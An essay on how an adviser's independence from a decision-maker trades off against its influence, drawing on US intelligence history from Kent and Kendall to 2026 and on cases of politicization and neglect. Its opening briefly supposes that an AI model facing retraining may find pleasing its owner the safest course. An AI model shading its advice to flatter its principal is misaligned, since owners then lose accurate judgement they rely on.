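# The trade-off between an adviser's independence and its influence

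## What independence and influence mean for an adviser

An adviser gives information or judgement to someone else, who then decides. Economists and political scientists call this decision-maker the principal. In politics, the principal is a leader, such as a president or minister. When the adviser is an AI model, the principal is its owner, the person or organisation that chooses, configures or trains the model and can stop using it.

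Most advisers depend on the people they advise. A president can dismiss an intelligence chief, and a company can retrain a model whose answers it dislikes, so the adviser's safest course is often to please. The obvious remedy is insulation, meaning rules or arrangements that stop a principal from rewarding, punishing or altering an adviser because of what it says. But insulation cannot make a principal listen, and an adviser at a distance may also lose guidance, which is what it learns from the principal about the questions, timetable, options and assumptions behind a decision. American intelligence analysts have argued over how close they should be to policymakers since 1949, when the analyst Sherman Kent published a book on their trade. In *The Perils of Politicization*, a handbook chapter that draws on 28 years at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Pillar writes, "Closeness buys exposure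 and presumably relevance; distance buys objectivity." He adds that intelligence officers have mostly settled the argument in favour of closeness.

### The American intelligence bodies

Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from US intelligence. Congress set up the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947. According to AllGov's *Office of the Director of National Intelligence*, the same act created a Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the agency, oversaw the rest of American intelligence and reported directly to the president. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks had exposed how little the agencies told one another, Congress gave the coordinating job to a new official, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). The DNI heads a group of 18 agencies and organisations, according to *What We Do*, a page from the DNI's office (ODNI).

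Treverton explains in *Why the director of national intelligence needs more than political loyalty* that the director heads the group of agencies but neither runs the others nor fully controls their budgets. From 2014 to 2017 Treverton chaired the National Intelligence Council, which does analysis for the director and draws on all the agencies. The council dates from 1979 and has an officer for each major region and subject. When a question arrives, the officer responsible calls in colleagues from the other agencies, and they argue until they have an answer, recording any disagreement that remains. This can take a few hours, but it may take months for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal written judgement about an uncertain matter.

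The President's Daily Brief is a faster product made up of short items on the most pressing matters. The CIA writes most of them. The DNI or a deputy briefed the president every day in most administrations, but only once or twice a week in Donald Trump's first term.

Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, is now the director of national intelligence (DNI). The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). He was the third person to lead the office that year, after Tulsi Gabbard, who resigned, and Bill Pulte, a housing regulator who filled in.

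### Kinds of independence

An adviser can be independent in at least five ways, and American law grants intelligence analysts some of these kinds of independence but not others.

Security of post means that the principal cannot remove an adviser for unwelcome advice. The DNI has no such protection. The president appoints the director, who by statute is under the president's "authority, direction, and control" (govinfo, *Director of National Intelligence*). Members of the National Intelligence Council in turn "serve at the pleasure of" the director (govinfo, *National Intelligence Council*). Ordinary staff were also vulnerable. On the day Clayton was confirmed, Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals, which he said amounted to about 30% of the staff employed a few weeks earlier. By November, Clayton was asking some of those who had left to return, according to an NBC News report cited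 in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

The law is firmer about analysts' control of their own conclusions. Since 1992 it has required analysis to be "timely, objective, [and] independent of political considerations", as Warner (2019) records in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*. As chair, Treverton received regular assessments of whether the council's work was drifting towards what policymakers wanted. The council's analysts are therefore supposed to write what they think, but for a director who can dismiss council members at will. This odd combination causes much of the trouble between analysts and leaders.

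An adviser with full control over its answers may still not choose the questions. In Treverton's last year, the council produced about 700 analyses, some 400 of them in response to requests from the national security adviser or one of the deputies. Such guidance keeps analysis useful, but it can also bias the analysis as a whole. Pillar argues that if a leader repeatedly asks for evidence on one side of a question, the volume of the replies will favour that side, however scrupulous each one is.

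Organisational separation concerns where the adviser sits. The statute keeps the DNI out of the Executive Office of the President, which houses the president's own staff, but it does not keep the person who holds the post out of policy. In October 2026 Clayton took over the White House's work on AI policy, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). In November he also became acting head of the White House cyber office, according to Isenstadt and Curi's *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (2026). The office of DNI remains as separate as it was, but its holder now helps to make policy on subjects that his agencies assess.

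An adviser that is free to publish has a second audience. The council has a little of this freedom. Most of its output is secret, but it has published a long-range survey of global trends every four years since 1997, the best-known of the public reports described in ODNI's *Who We Are*. Its analysts, however, are not free to correct a leader in public. Pillar says that officers who tried to round out a misleading official account would at once be accused of pursuing their own policy. But the leader can publish their work whenever it suits him. President George W. Bush disliked a 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme and expected it to leak, so he ordered its release to limit the damage.

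A tenured professor who writes about foreign policy has all five kinds of independence, and perhaps no reader in government at all.

### Steps of influence

Influence is the difference advice makes to a decision. Advice has to pass through several steps before it can affect one, and it can fail at any of them.

An adviser's influence begins with access. "You have to be in the room," said Richard Helms, who directed the CIA under Presidents Johnson and Nixon, in a remark repeated in a CIA interview. A legal title does not guarantee that access. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) is by statute the president's "principal adviser" on intelligence, but the director's influence has depended on the president's confidence from the beginning, and CIA directors have often been closer to the president, according to Just Security's *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026).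 When US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, White House photographs showed the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, beside Trump during the operation. Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, had been excluded from the planning, according to press reports. Trump could have dismissed either of them, so formal independence cannot explain why only Ratcliffe was in the room.

Next, someone has to read or hear the advice. An excellent daily brief can arrive on time and still go unopened. In June 2026, Treverton could not tell whether the president's briefings were still happening.

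The reader then has to believe the advice. Bush plainly knew what was in the 2007 estimate, but he thought its wording exaggerated Iran's restraint. He later wondered whether the analysts had overcorrected for their mistake on Iraq, or had even been trying to influence policy. Nixon was more distrustful. Warner quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recalling that Nixon thought of the CIA as a refuge for Ivy League intellectuals who opposed him. An adviser with that reputation can attend a meeting every morning and still have little influence.

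Last, the advice has to change what the leader does. Before the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Trump reportedly received assessments that warned of the risks of joining Israel's campaign, but he joined it anyway. Just Security suggests that, if the reporting is accurate, this was less a failure of intelligence than a failure by the policymaker. That may be right, but the outcome alone doesn't prove it. A leader can fully believe a warning about risks and still go ahead because he puts more weight on his aims, and an intelligence analyst has no special standing to judge those aims. Similarly, a leader who does what an adviser recommended may have intended to do it all along, in which case the advice had no influence.

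### Politicization and neglect

Advice can go wrong in two broad ways, and the literature has a word for only one of them. Politicization means bending an assessment to suit a policy or political preference, whether the leader or the analyst does it. Warner notes that Kent did not use the word in his 1949 book or its 1965 reissue, and that "politicization of intelligence" began to appear in English-language books only in the 1970s. Some writers use the term more broadly. Pillar includes a leader's misleading use of intelligence in public, even where the underlying assessment is sound. The political scientist Richard Betts also allows a harmless sense, in which an analyst packages an assessment to engage a policymaker's concerns. The narrower meaning, a bent assessment, is the relevant one for the trade-off.

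Soft politicization occurs when analysts tone down, hedge or withhold an unwelcome judgement to avoid offending a leader, without being directly ordered to. Pillar believes that most politicization is of this sort, and that very few instances can be proved, because no one can show what the same analysts would have written under a different government.

Neglect occurs when a leader disregards advice without trying to change it. Neglect and politicization tend to occur on the same issues because both stem from a leader's strong prior preference. Pillar concedes that on such issues policymakers are unlikely to leave their chosen course "no matter what intelligence says". Insulation addresses politicization but does not directly address neglect, and the worry behind the whole debate is that it makes neglect worse.

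### A worked example

In an invented example, a leader faces a long run of yes-or-no decisions and gets 60% of them right on her own. She can have one of two advisers. The distant adviser is right 90% of the time, but she follows its advice in only 20% of cases. The close adviser has given up some independence of judgement and is right 70% of the time, but she follows its advice in 90% of cases. When she doesn't follow her adviser, she relies on her own judgement, which is still right 60% of the time.

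- With the distant adviser: 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 60% = 66% right decisions.
- With the close adviser: 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 60% = 69% right decisions.

The close adviser is less accurate but leads to better decisions. The improvement on the leader's own 60% accuracy equals the share of cases in which she heeds the adviser multiplied by the adviser's lead over her in accuracy. The distant adviser therefore adds 0.20 × 30, or 6 percentage points, and the close one adds 0.90 × 10, or 9. The distant adviser would add more if she heeded it in more than 30% of cases, because 0.30 × 30 is also 9. If closeness lowers the adviser's accuracy to 60%, the adviser adds nothing however often she heeds it, and below 60% heeding it makes her decisions worse.

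The flaw in this arithmetic is that it counts advice as heeded even when the leader already agreed with it. Suppose that in every 100 decisions the leader and the close adviser agree on 90, of which both get 60 right and 30 wrong. On the other 10, the adviser is right and she is wrong. The adviser's accuracy is still 70% and hers is still 60%. Now suppose that she heeds the adviser only when it agrees with her. She still follows its advice 90% of the time, but she ignores it on the 10 decisions where it would have corrected her. She therefore decides exactly as she would have alone, and is right 60 times in 100, not 69.

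The count can also mislead in the other direction. If the distant adviser and the leader make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 42 decisions in 100, and the adviser will be right on 36 of those. If the leader heeds it in 20 cases as before, but all 20 are chosen at random from the disagreements, she gets about 74 decisions right instead of 66. That is about 14 more than if she had ignored it, whereas heeding it in 20 cases where they already agreed would have added none.

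The comparison of 66% with 69% therefore assumes that whether the leader follows advice doesn't depend on what the advice says. She must be as ready to follow advice that contradicts her as advice that flatters her, and no more or less likely to follow advice when it is right than when it is wrong. The following sections examine whether real principals come close to meeting these conditions.

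## How distance costs an adviser its audience

The worked example did not explain why the leader followed her distant adviser in only 20% of cases. American intelligence officers have argued since the 1940s that distant advisers do not learn what decision-makers need. They then answer the wrong questions, or answer the right ones too late, and people stop reading their work. Critics usually direct this argument against Sherman Kent, whose 1949 book became the standard case for keeping analysts apart from policymakers, but Kent accepted most of the argument.

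### Kent's bargain

Kent had seen analysts work directly for policymakers, and the result dismayed him. He was a Yale historian who spent most of the Second World War in the research branch of an intelligence agency, the Office of Strategic Services. When the government abolished the agency in 1945, the branch's 1,500 staff moved to the State Department, and Kent soon became acting director of their new office. The department then divided the researchers among its regional policy bureaus, where they took orders from the assistant secretaries in charge. Kent resigned in mid-1946 and began his book. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* is by Davis, a CIA analyst who had worked under Kent and who believes that Kent wanted above all to preserve the link between first-rate scholarship and national defence.

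Kent opposed putting researchers next to policymakers, but there was a serious argument for it. Donald Russell, an assistant secretary of state, warned that a research unit outside operations would tend to produce "theoretical judgments with little basis in reality". Kerbel and Olcott, in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, write that Russell's plan never took effect in any meaningful way, perhaps partly because a board Kent chaired had undercut it. That is hard to reconcile with Davis's account, in which the researchers did go to work for the bureaus.

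He thought good administration could deal with some of its faults. A firm manager could, for example, stop policy officials from using analysts as spare operational staff or burying them in trivial questions. But he saw no cure for analysis that bent towards a boss's wishes and fears. He mainly meant the ordinary office "line" or "slant" on a subject, rather than pressure to support the president's declared policy. In his view, analysts had enough trouble reaching a sound judgement on a hard question without also wondering which answer the boss wanted.

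Kent's analysts would therefore stand behind policymakers "with the book open at the right page", pointing out facts that the policymakers were neglecting and, on request, analysing alternative courses of action without choosing between them. Yet he also held that intelligence is useless if people ignore it, whatever their reason, and that analysts cannot serve someone whose mind they do not know. He conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. So he proposed that the government keep analysts administratively separate from the officials they served, but that everyone "keep trying every known device" to make the two sides familiar with each other.

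Once analysts have their own agency, director and building, they stay separate from the people they advise without further effort. The bargain is weak because familiarity lasts, and guidance reaches the analysts, only as long as busy people on both sides keep talking to each other. Kent warned that the relationship would probably disappear when they relaxed the effort.

In a 1948 letter to the CIA's director, Kent predicted that the agency's analytic office would suffer from a lack of guidance because it had no policymaker of its own to serve. To remedy this, he wanted one of its analysts to attend staff discussions at the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. The analyst would learn exactly what the council needed, while the council would learn what the analysts could do and might then change its request. Kent doubted that a go-between without expert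 knowledge could manage either.

The journalist Walter Lippmann had proposed this kind of separation about a quarter of a century before Kent, in *Public Opinion*. He wanted a class of "intelligence officials" independent of both their department head and the congressional committees that dealt with the department. They would have tenure for life, and only a trial by their colleagues could remove them. The investigating staff and the executing staff would answer to different heads and have no interest in each other's success. Lippmann saw this as the only institutional safeguard for impartial analysis, and Kent quoted him with approval. The proposed officials would have been far better insulated than the National Intelligence Council is today.

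### Kendall's objections

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run Latin American research at the CIA, reviewed Kent's book in 1949. He thought the improvement would be very small if the government adopted all of Kent's proposals.

Kendall's central complaint was that Kent wanted analysts to predict events when they should be helping policymakers to influence them. He wrote that Kent treated the course of events as a tape already printed inside a machine, and the analyst's job as telling the planners how it read. Kendall's example was Charles de Gaulle, who was then out of office in France. An analyst might predict that de Gaulle would come to power in six months, but Kendall thought this kind of "absolute" prediction was the wrong thing to ask for. He wanted the analyst to identify the factors that would determine whether and when de Gaulle came to power, and to explain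 how outsiders could affect them. Knowing those factors would let a policymaker try to influence the outcome rather than only prepare for it.

He also attacked the rule that kept analysts out of American affairs. He complained that they had to stop their research at the three-mile limit, even when the subject they were following extended into the United States. Because they treated American policy as a domestic matter, they considered only the policy already in force. This seems to me the most damaging of his points, because it concerns accuracy as well as usefulness. Nobody can forecast what a foreign government will do without assuming something about what the United States will do, and a leader choosing between three policies needs a forecast for each.

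Kendall also wanted a different audience. He accused Kent of writing for official planners, such as George Kennan at the State Department. Kendall thought the crucial task was to inform the "politically responsible laymen" whose picture of the world lay behind the great decisions, and he apparently included the leaders of Congress among them. He also thought Kent's analysts would be overwhelmed by documents, and he wanted to recruit people trained in social theory and give them time to think.

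Kent and Kendall agreed more about guidance than Kendall's tone suggests. Both thought that analysts needed it from policymakers and were not getting it on the biggest questions. Kent advised analysts to keep asking, but Kendall did not expect policymakers to provide any until analysts offered them more in return. If Kendall was right, Kent's bargain could not work however hard analysts tried, because people who only describe the world have little to offer in exchange for guidance.

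Later writers have made this exchange into a founding debate. Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong*, describes a post-war argument over the role of intelligence in which Kent and Kendall were the defining voices. Davis looked for such a debate and found hardly any sign of one. Officials in the late 1940s were mostly arguing about what kind of central agency to build and how it should relate to the departments. Other reviewers of Kent's book said little or nothing about relations with policymakers, and few people shared Kendall's views. Kent thanked Kendall for reading the manuscript but made no major changes to the chapter in question. He did keep a torn-out copy of the review, on which he mocked Kendall's reference to his experience as an intelligence "official". Davis worked from Kent's own papers and interviewed several of Kendall's former colleagues, so I would trust his version.

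### Kent's three wishes

Kent cared less about guidance as he grew older. He ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, and in a draft memoir he seemed proud that he had never bothered to find out where key policymakers stood on the questions his office was assessing. He told a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" would start to serve power instead of truth.

In a talk in London in the mid-1960s, Sherman Kent imagined a good fairy offering analysts three wishes. They would ask to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the better. Kent thought that analysts who put influence first would end up with none, because they would come to seem "just another policy voice, and an unwanted one at that". If they concentrated on knowledge and credibility, influence might follow without their seeking it, as he said it often had.

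Under the bargain of 1949, separation protected an analyst's judgement but threatened his influence. In London, Kent went further and suggested that separation could protect influence too, because leaders are more likely to believe an adviser who is not campaigning for anything. In the worked example, distance might therefore raise the share of cases in which the leader heeds her adviser, but only if she reads the advice.

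### From missing guidance to unread papers

The 1950s were good years for Kent's model, largely because of the way President Eisenhower worked. His National Security Council held regular, planned meetings, and its briefing books usually reflected the relevant estimates. Officials who were about to discuss an estimate in front of the president had a reason to read it, and to share what they knew with the analysts while they were still writing. Personal ties also helped. For part of the decade, the CIA's chief of analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning, who had been at law school together, shared the drive to work.

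President Kennedy made decisions less formally than Eisenhower had, and the analysts often found out too late to contribute. Davis remembers Ray Cline, by then the CIA's chief of analysis, comparing the two presidents at a staff meeting in 1963. Cline said policymaking under Eisenhower had been like American football, because the team huddled before each play and could call a play for the analysts. Under Kennedy it was like basketball, with the players in constant motion.

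Kent ran the estimates office under both presidents. Its formal separation from policy stayed the same, but the presidents worked differently. The most effective way to inform a president changes with every administration, according to Brookings' *The U.S. Intelligence Community and Foreign Policy* (2009), and a distant adviser is badly placed to notice the change.

In the early 1960s, the CIA also moved its headquarters from central Washington to Langley, in suburban Virginia, which put analysts further from policymakers socially as well as physically. Over the next two decades the analysts became more specialised and, in Davis's view, more self-satisfied. They generally did not see the lack of guidance as a serious problem, because they expected good work to command attention. Behavioural research gives some reason to doubt that it does. Fischhoff (2011) points out in *Communicating About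 Analysis* that people who deal intensely with members of their own group can lose touch with how differently others see the world, and that people often misread one another's aims.

Official reviewers went on to describe much the same failure for thirty years, and Kerbel and Olcott quote four of their reports:

- In 1966, the CIA's inspector general found that nobody had defined what the government really needed from intelligence. The agencies therefore relied on their own assumptions and collected nearly everything, just in case, which made the important items harder to spot.
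- In 1971, James Schlesinger of the White House budget office traced the causes in order. Policymakers did not say what they wanted. Analysts, unsure what anyone would ask for next, encouraged collectors to gather data without priorities. The collectors then went for quantity over quality.
- In 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church found that senior officials rarely, if ever, went through a product with the analysts and explained how to improve it. The agencies were evaluating their own performance with no real feedback.
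- In 1996, the Aspin-Brown commission, which Congress had set up to consider what intelligence the country needed after the Cold War, concluded that intelligence "must be closer to those it serves".

Without feedback, an adviser can lose its audience and keep producing as much as before, so the problem can persist. A newspaper that bores its readers loses sales, and the publisher soon finds out. But policymakers pay nothing for intelligence, so they ask for information about everything and have no need to cancel what they don't read. In 2010, Kerbel and Olcott thought that virtually no delivery system in American intelligence had an easy way to check whether anyone was using the papers it sent out.

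Paul Miller, who worked on Afghanistan at the National Security Council, described many of the papers he received as "irrelevant and wasted". They were highly polished, but they had to compete with the staff's own experience and the headlines in the *New York Times*. His colleagues wanted quick fact-checking, rapid analysis and short pieces they could test their instincts against.

Distance can also damage an adviser's credibility with people who do read its advice. Davis (2003), in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, recounts how Kent discussed this problem in lectures to trainee analysts in the early 1970s. Issuing a warning takes an analyst little effort, and he most fears failing to warn of a disaster. The policymaker bears the burden of acting on the warning. Kent guessed that even a minor crisis in a small country might tie up a hundred officials in meetings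 and cables. Analysts therefore warn too often, and policymakers, who know this, discount their warnings more after each false alarm. Kent considered a warning complete only when the policymaker had heard it, believed it and acted on it. His main remedy was more talk between the two sides, so for this problem at least he still thought they were too far apart.

### The case for moving closer

In the 1980s, the CIA's managers adopted much of what Kendall had asked for. Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis from 1982 to 1986, had served on the National Security Council staff and seen which papers people there valued and which they scorned. He complained that the agency's analysts understood the workings of foreign governments but not those of Washington. He wanted every assessment to spell out its implications for US policy and, ideally, to point to an opportunity or threat facing the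 official reading it. He argued that analysts who were not "down in the trenches with the policymakers" could not produce relevant or timely work.

Many analysts disliked Gates's idea that they should pursue guidance from policymakers, and some would later accuse him of politicizing their work. Davis was then teaching a course for experienced analysts, and his students regularly cited Kent against Gates. They had Kent's later views in mind, because in 1949 he had wanted analysts to pursue guidance as hard as Gates did.

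Even so, by the early 1990s analysts were writing many more memoranda at the request of particular officials and briefing them in person more often. According to Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, a 1994 report on a seminar of 60 intelligence officers and policymakers called closeness "the new orthodoxy".

The review panels of 1996 still found policymakers dissatisfied, though complaints should have fallen off if distance had been the main problem. The Aspin-Brown commission accepted that closeness might bias analysis, but it thought the risk manageable and irrelevance the greater danger. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations took a similar view. Its project director, Richard Haass, later told senior CIA analysts that they had to produce results and "must not produce literature". The long-range analysis that Kent cared about most did particularly badly. In the decade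 and a half after the Cold War, the government's production and use of strategic intelligence fell to "egregiously low levels", according to the CIA's *The State of Strategic Intelligence*. This does not prove that closeness failed, because the Soviet Union had gone, news had become plentiful, and the panels may have been judging analysts by a rising standard. Closeness itself may also have shifted effort towards short answers to the day's questions, because busy officials ask for those.

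Carmen Medina, who later ran the CIA's analysis, was more candid than most advocates of closeness about its drawbacks. She wrote in 2002 that analysts who want to affect policy choose their topics to suit policymakers, and to that extent stop being neutral. She thought that analysts who had to choose between detachment and impact should choose impact. According to the textbook chapter *How Do I Deal With Politicization*, she also distinguished neutrality, which implies some distance from the client, from integrity, which means giving the fullest answer even when the client doesn't want to hear it and is possible at close range. Some analysts can no doubt manage this, but Kent kept analysts away from policymakers because he doubted that people would go on giving unwelcome answers to a boss, and Medina's distinction does not settle whether he was right.

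One of the chapter's authors had been the national intelligence officer for Latin America, and his experience supports Kendall's hunch about trade. Policymakers became much more willing to see him when he could offer useful ideas as well as warnings. Over the years he tried to offer as many ideas as warnings.

Kerbel and Olcott wanted to replace Kent's model, in which analysts delivered a finished product to "customers". They proposed that analysts have clients instead, as lawyers do. The adviser would start by asking what the policymaker wanted to accomplish, because the policymaker's initial request might not serve that goal. The two would then work on the problem together, in private. The adviser would accept the goal as legitimate and argue, strenuously if necessary, about how to reach it. He would also have more reason to think before issuing a warning, because a false alarm would weaken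 his client's trust.

Such an adviser would have all the guidance Kent could have wished for, but less independence. Kerbel and Olcott expect him to tell the client if a goal seems undesirable or too costly. If the client persists, the adviser can help or leave, and if he leaves, he gives up his access and makes no public protest.

They support the proposal with a story from Thomas Fingar, who worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau before becoming the country's most senior official for intelligence analysis. Fingar had just briefed Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, on new information about a country in the Middle East. She asked what she should do about it. He reminded her that he was an analyst and didn't do policy. She replied that she didn't do analysis, and asked again. He still hesitated, because he felt he knew too little about her objectives. Albright said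 she was asking because she respected his judgement, and she wanted his opinion even though she might not follow it. Fingar then explained how he thought she should see the problem and suggested a course of action.

The story shows that at least one leader wanted more from an analyst than Kent thought he should volunteer. It also shows the value of guidance, since Fingar said he held back because he didn't know her aims. But the story ends with his suggestion, before her decision, so it is evidence that he had access to her but not that he influenced her.

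### Is distance really the cause?

FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) points out that even a perfect estimate is useless until it finds a receptive reader. Distance is only one thing that might make a reader unreceptive, and most of the evidence so far would look much the same if leaders were ignoring analysts for other reasons.

Leaders may trust their own judgement more than an analyst's. Many reached high office because they had shown good judgement and built long relationships with their foreign counterparts. An anonymous assessment by a junior official probably won't impress such a person, according to an article in War on the Rocks. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes policymakers as usually knowing more about international affairs than the CIA managers who edit the analysts' drafts. Leaders may also want certainty, which no analyst can supply. Steinberg,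 who writes from experience on both sides in *Policymakers Perspective*, attributes much of the disaffection to this desire, although he also blames the wall between analysts and policymakers.

Policymakers also have plenty of other sources. During the Cold War, American intelligence sometimes had a near monopoly on information about closed societies. In a 2023 survey that Gomez cites, 52% of policymakers said they used open sources for their daily information and 66% for breaking news. Yet more than 73% of respondents said they consumed intelligence every day, and satisfaction was very high, though they reported that it had less influence on their daily decisions. Gomez reads these results as a case for his proposal to place analysts permanently in policy offices. To me they suggest that many officials read the analysis, like it, and then decide on other grounds.

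The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin attributes that pattern to policymakers assessing the situation for themselves before they decide, so that an analyst's assessment duplicates a step they have already taken. It is redundant if it agrees with theirs, and they prefer their own if it doesn't. They are like the leader in the worked example, who heeds her adviser only when the two already agree. Moving the analyst closer to them would not change that. Brown favours closeness but concedes part of the point. He sees no evidence that policymakers change their minds when an analyst presents a hard fact, and he thinks they often pick out intelligence to support decisions they have already made. He would therefore involve analysts from the start, before anyone has settled on a view.

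Timing is a better argument for closeness than the usual complaint about irrelevant papers. An analyst who is present early can affect a policymaker's first assessment, whereas a report that arrives afterwards can only confirm or contradict it. Consistent with this, Marrin has suggested that analysis may matter less in the high policy of presidents and cabinet secretaries than in shaping understanding at the working levels of government, where officials prepare the options. He has also argued that keeping analysts and policymakers apart does not necessarily remove bias, and that bringing them together does not necessarily create it.

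The September 1962 estimate on Cuba is a good test because people have blamed its error on opposite faults. Kent's office judged it highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would station offensive missiles on the island, and within weeks photographs proved the office wrong. Brown argues that the analysts were too detached from policy to appreciate how threatening American actions, including the recent placing of missiles in Turkey, looked to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kent thought that analysts and policymakers had been too close in their thinking. After the crisis, he asked four of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union whether they had believed the estimate, and all four said they had. They were senior diplomats with long experience of policy, so isolation from policy cannot fully explain the mistake. The estimate also did not lose its audience through distance, since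 its readers accepted it readily and it agreed with what they already thought.

Working closer to Henry Kissinger did not win intelligence analysts a hearing, because he trusted his own analysis more. As Nixon's national security adviser, he had little time for the CIA's analysis, which the agency's remoteness could explain. But when he became secretary of state in 1973, the State Department's intelligence bureau became part of his own organisation, and according to Davis his low opinion of analysts extended to that bureau too. Ray Cline, who had moved there from the CIA, resigned as the bureau's director and criticised Kissinger in print for ignoring intelligence assessments.

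Distance may also result from trouble between analysts and leaders. Lamanna (2011) compared the United States with the United Kingdom, where analysts and policymakers work much more closely together. He argues that American government is larger, more open and less centralized, which gives people stronger incentives to politicize intelligence. In his account, the Americans keep more distance to reduce the opportunity. If he is right, a country that copied the British arrangement without sharing British conditions might get much more politicization. Similarly, a president who distrusts his analysts will tell them less and see them less often. An outside observer will then find that the president ignores the analysts who are distant from him, although the distrust came before the distance.

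The official reviews cannot separate these possibilities, because they rely almost entirely on testimony. Panels asked policymakers and analysts what was wrong, and both tended to say they needed more contact. In 1977, CIA officers interviewed a varied group of producers and users of analysis, most of whom considered close cooperation essential. CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) draws on dozens of later interviews in which former policymakers defined good support as regular contact with people who understood their needs and deadlines. They were better placed to know whether a paper had arrived late or missed the point than whether it would have changed their minds if it had been on time. It is also easier to tell an interviewer that you didn't get what you needed than to admit that you had already decided.

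The reviews also involved some of the same people. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, discusses five critiques from the 1990s, and two former officials, Richard Kerr and Morton Abramowitz, sat on the panels behind two of them. Davis belonged to the working group behind another and testified to the Aspin-Brown commission, which quoted him to support its view that irrelevance was the greater danger. Several of the earlier reviews had a different purpose. Kerbel and Olcott note that worries about cost drove both Schlesinger's report and much of the Aspin-Brown inquiry.

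The Aspin-Brown commission found that high-level officials who had a personal briefer, an analyst on loan or an intelligence liaison officer were generally satisfied with the support they received, while many others felt that analysts served them badly. This is only a rough comparison, because officials with that kind of help are mostly senior and may have been keener on intelligence to begin with. The commission was also measuring satisfaction, which an adviser can increase by being agreeable. None of the reviews attempted a fair test, which would give personal analysts to some officials but not to others in similar jobs, and then look for decisions that the advice had changed.

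## How closeness bends an adviser's judgement

An adviser who works closely with a leader learns from the same conversations what the leader needs to know and what they would like to hear. Closeness can distort advice in several ways, most of which don't require anyone to behave improperly.

### How a leader's wishes reach the analyst

A direct order to change a conclusion is the crudest method and probably the least effective. Pillar argues that officials seldom try it and often fail when they do, because analysts know that any fair observer would take their side. Orders work better on an analyst's superiors. In September 1967 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only the favourable developments in the Vietnam War. The agency's Vietnam staff refused to write it, but another office did so at the request of Richard Helms, the director. Helms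 attached a note protesting that the list misrepresented the war. Rostow removed the note and gave the president the list, according to Harold Ford's history of the period for the CIA.

Repeated questioning is harder to judge, because asking an analyst to look again may just be part of a leader's job. *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) defended the practice while the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were disagreeing about Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda. Davis wrote that an analyst who puts the odds against something at three to one is ready to move on, but a policymaker may think a one-in-four chance is well worth pursuing. He thought officials were entitled to change the question, challenge the evidence and ask for another paper.

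Officials can raise or lower the standard of proof. Davis recalls William Casey, the CIA director under President Reagan, insisting that a lack of evidence for a Soviet role in terrorism did not disprove it. Another official, faced with good evidence of something unwelcome, told the analyst that the evidence would not secure a murder conviction. Either argument is reasonable on its own, but an official who accepts weaker evidence only for claims he likes will bias the analysis much as one-sided questions do.

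Managers can apply the same double standard before they release a paper. Pillar describes managers who ask tougher questions about drafts that will annoy policymakers and send those drafts back more often. Analysts then soften the next draft or choose another subject.

Robert Gates faced a similar charge in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush nominated him to run the CIA. At his confirmation hearings, several former colleagues, including Harold Ford, accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union in the 1980s to suit Casey. One complaint concerned a 1985 paper that set out the case for Soviet involvement in the shooting of Pope John Paul II without giving proper weight to the case against. Gates denied slanting intelligence, other colleagues defended him, and the Senate confirmed him by 64 votes to 31.

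In March 1992 Gates answered the analysts in a speech at the CIA. He defined politicization as deliberately distorting analysis to favour a line of thinking regardless of the evidence, but he acknowledged that many of them also used the word for managers who drove a particular view through the review process. He promised an ombudsman to hear complaints, and he reminded analysts that their papers belonged to the agency and that editing was not in itself corruption. The two meanings help explain why the dispute never ended. Gates's definition required his accusers to prove intent, but by their own definition they only had to show that unwelcome drafts fared worse.

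Leaders can also influence analysis by choosing who does it. Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, describes how Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the top managers of the National Intelligence Council after it produced an assessment that undercut the legal basis for deporting Venezuelan migrants. Those who remain know about the dismissals. Betts thinks CIA analysts used to be safer than most because their agency is not part of a policy department whose chiefs could damage their careers, but that this protection now seems to be gone.

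Soft politicization needs none of these measures. Analysts can learn a leader's preferences from the newspapers, as Pillar points out, and many of their questions are so finely balanced that a slight preference will settle them. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from intercepted messages whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers for a second time in the Gulf of Tonkin. One of the agency's historians later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration plainly wanted to announce an attack, and the analysts reported one. Later research suggests that there was none, but by then Congress had passed the resolution that authorised the war. (Economists call an adviser who anticipates the boss's opinion a yes-man, and have modelled when it pays to be one.)

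Sometimes an adviser and a leader believe the same thing. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, calls this excessive harmony and treats it as a separate failure because it involves no manipulation. In December 1967 CIA officers in Saigon warned that the enemy was preparing an all-out offensive. George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, sent their paper to the White House with a note saying that its assumptions looked questionable from Washington. Carver saw the secretary of defence every week and shared much of the administration's optimism. But nearly all the Vietnam analysts at CIA headquarters also rejected the warning, and few of them had his access, so closeness to policymakers cannot be the whole explanation.

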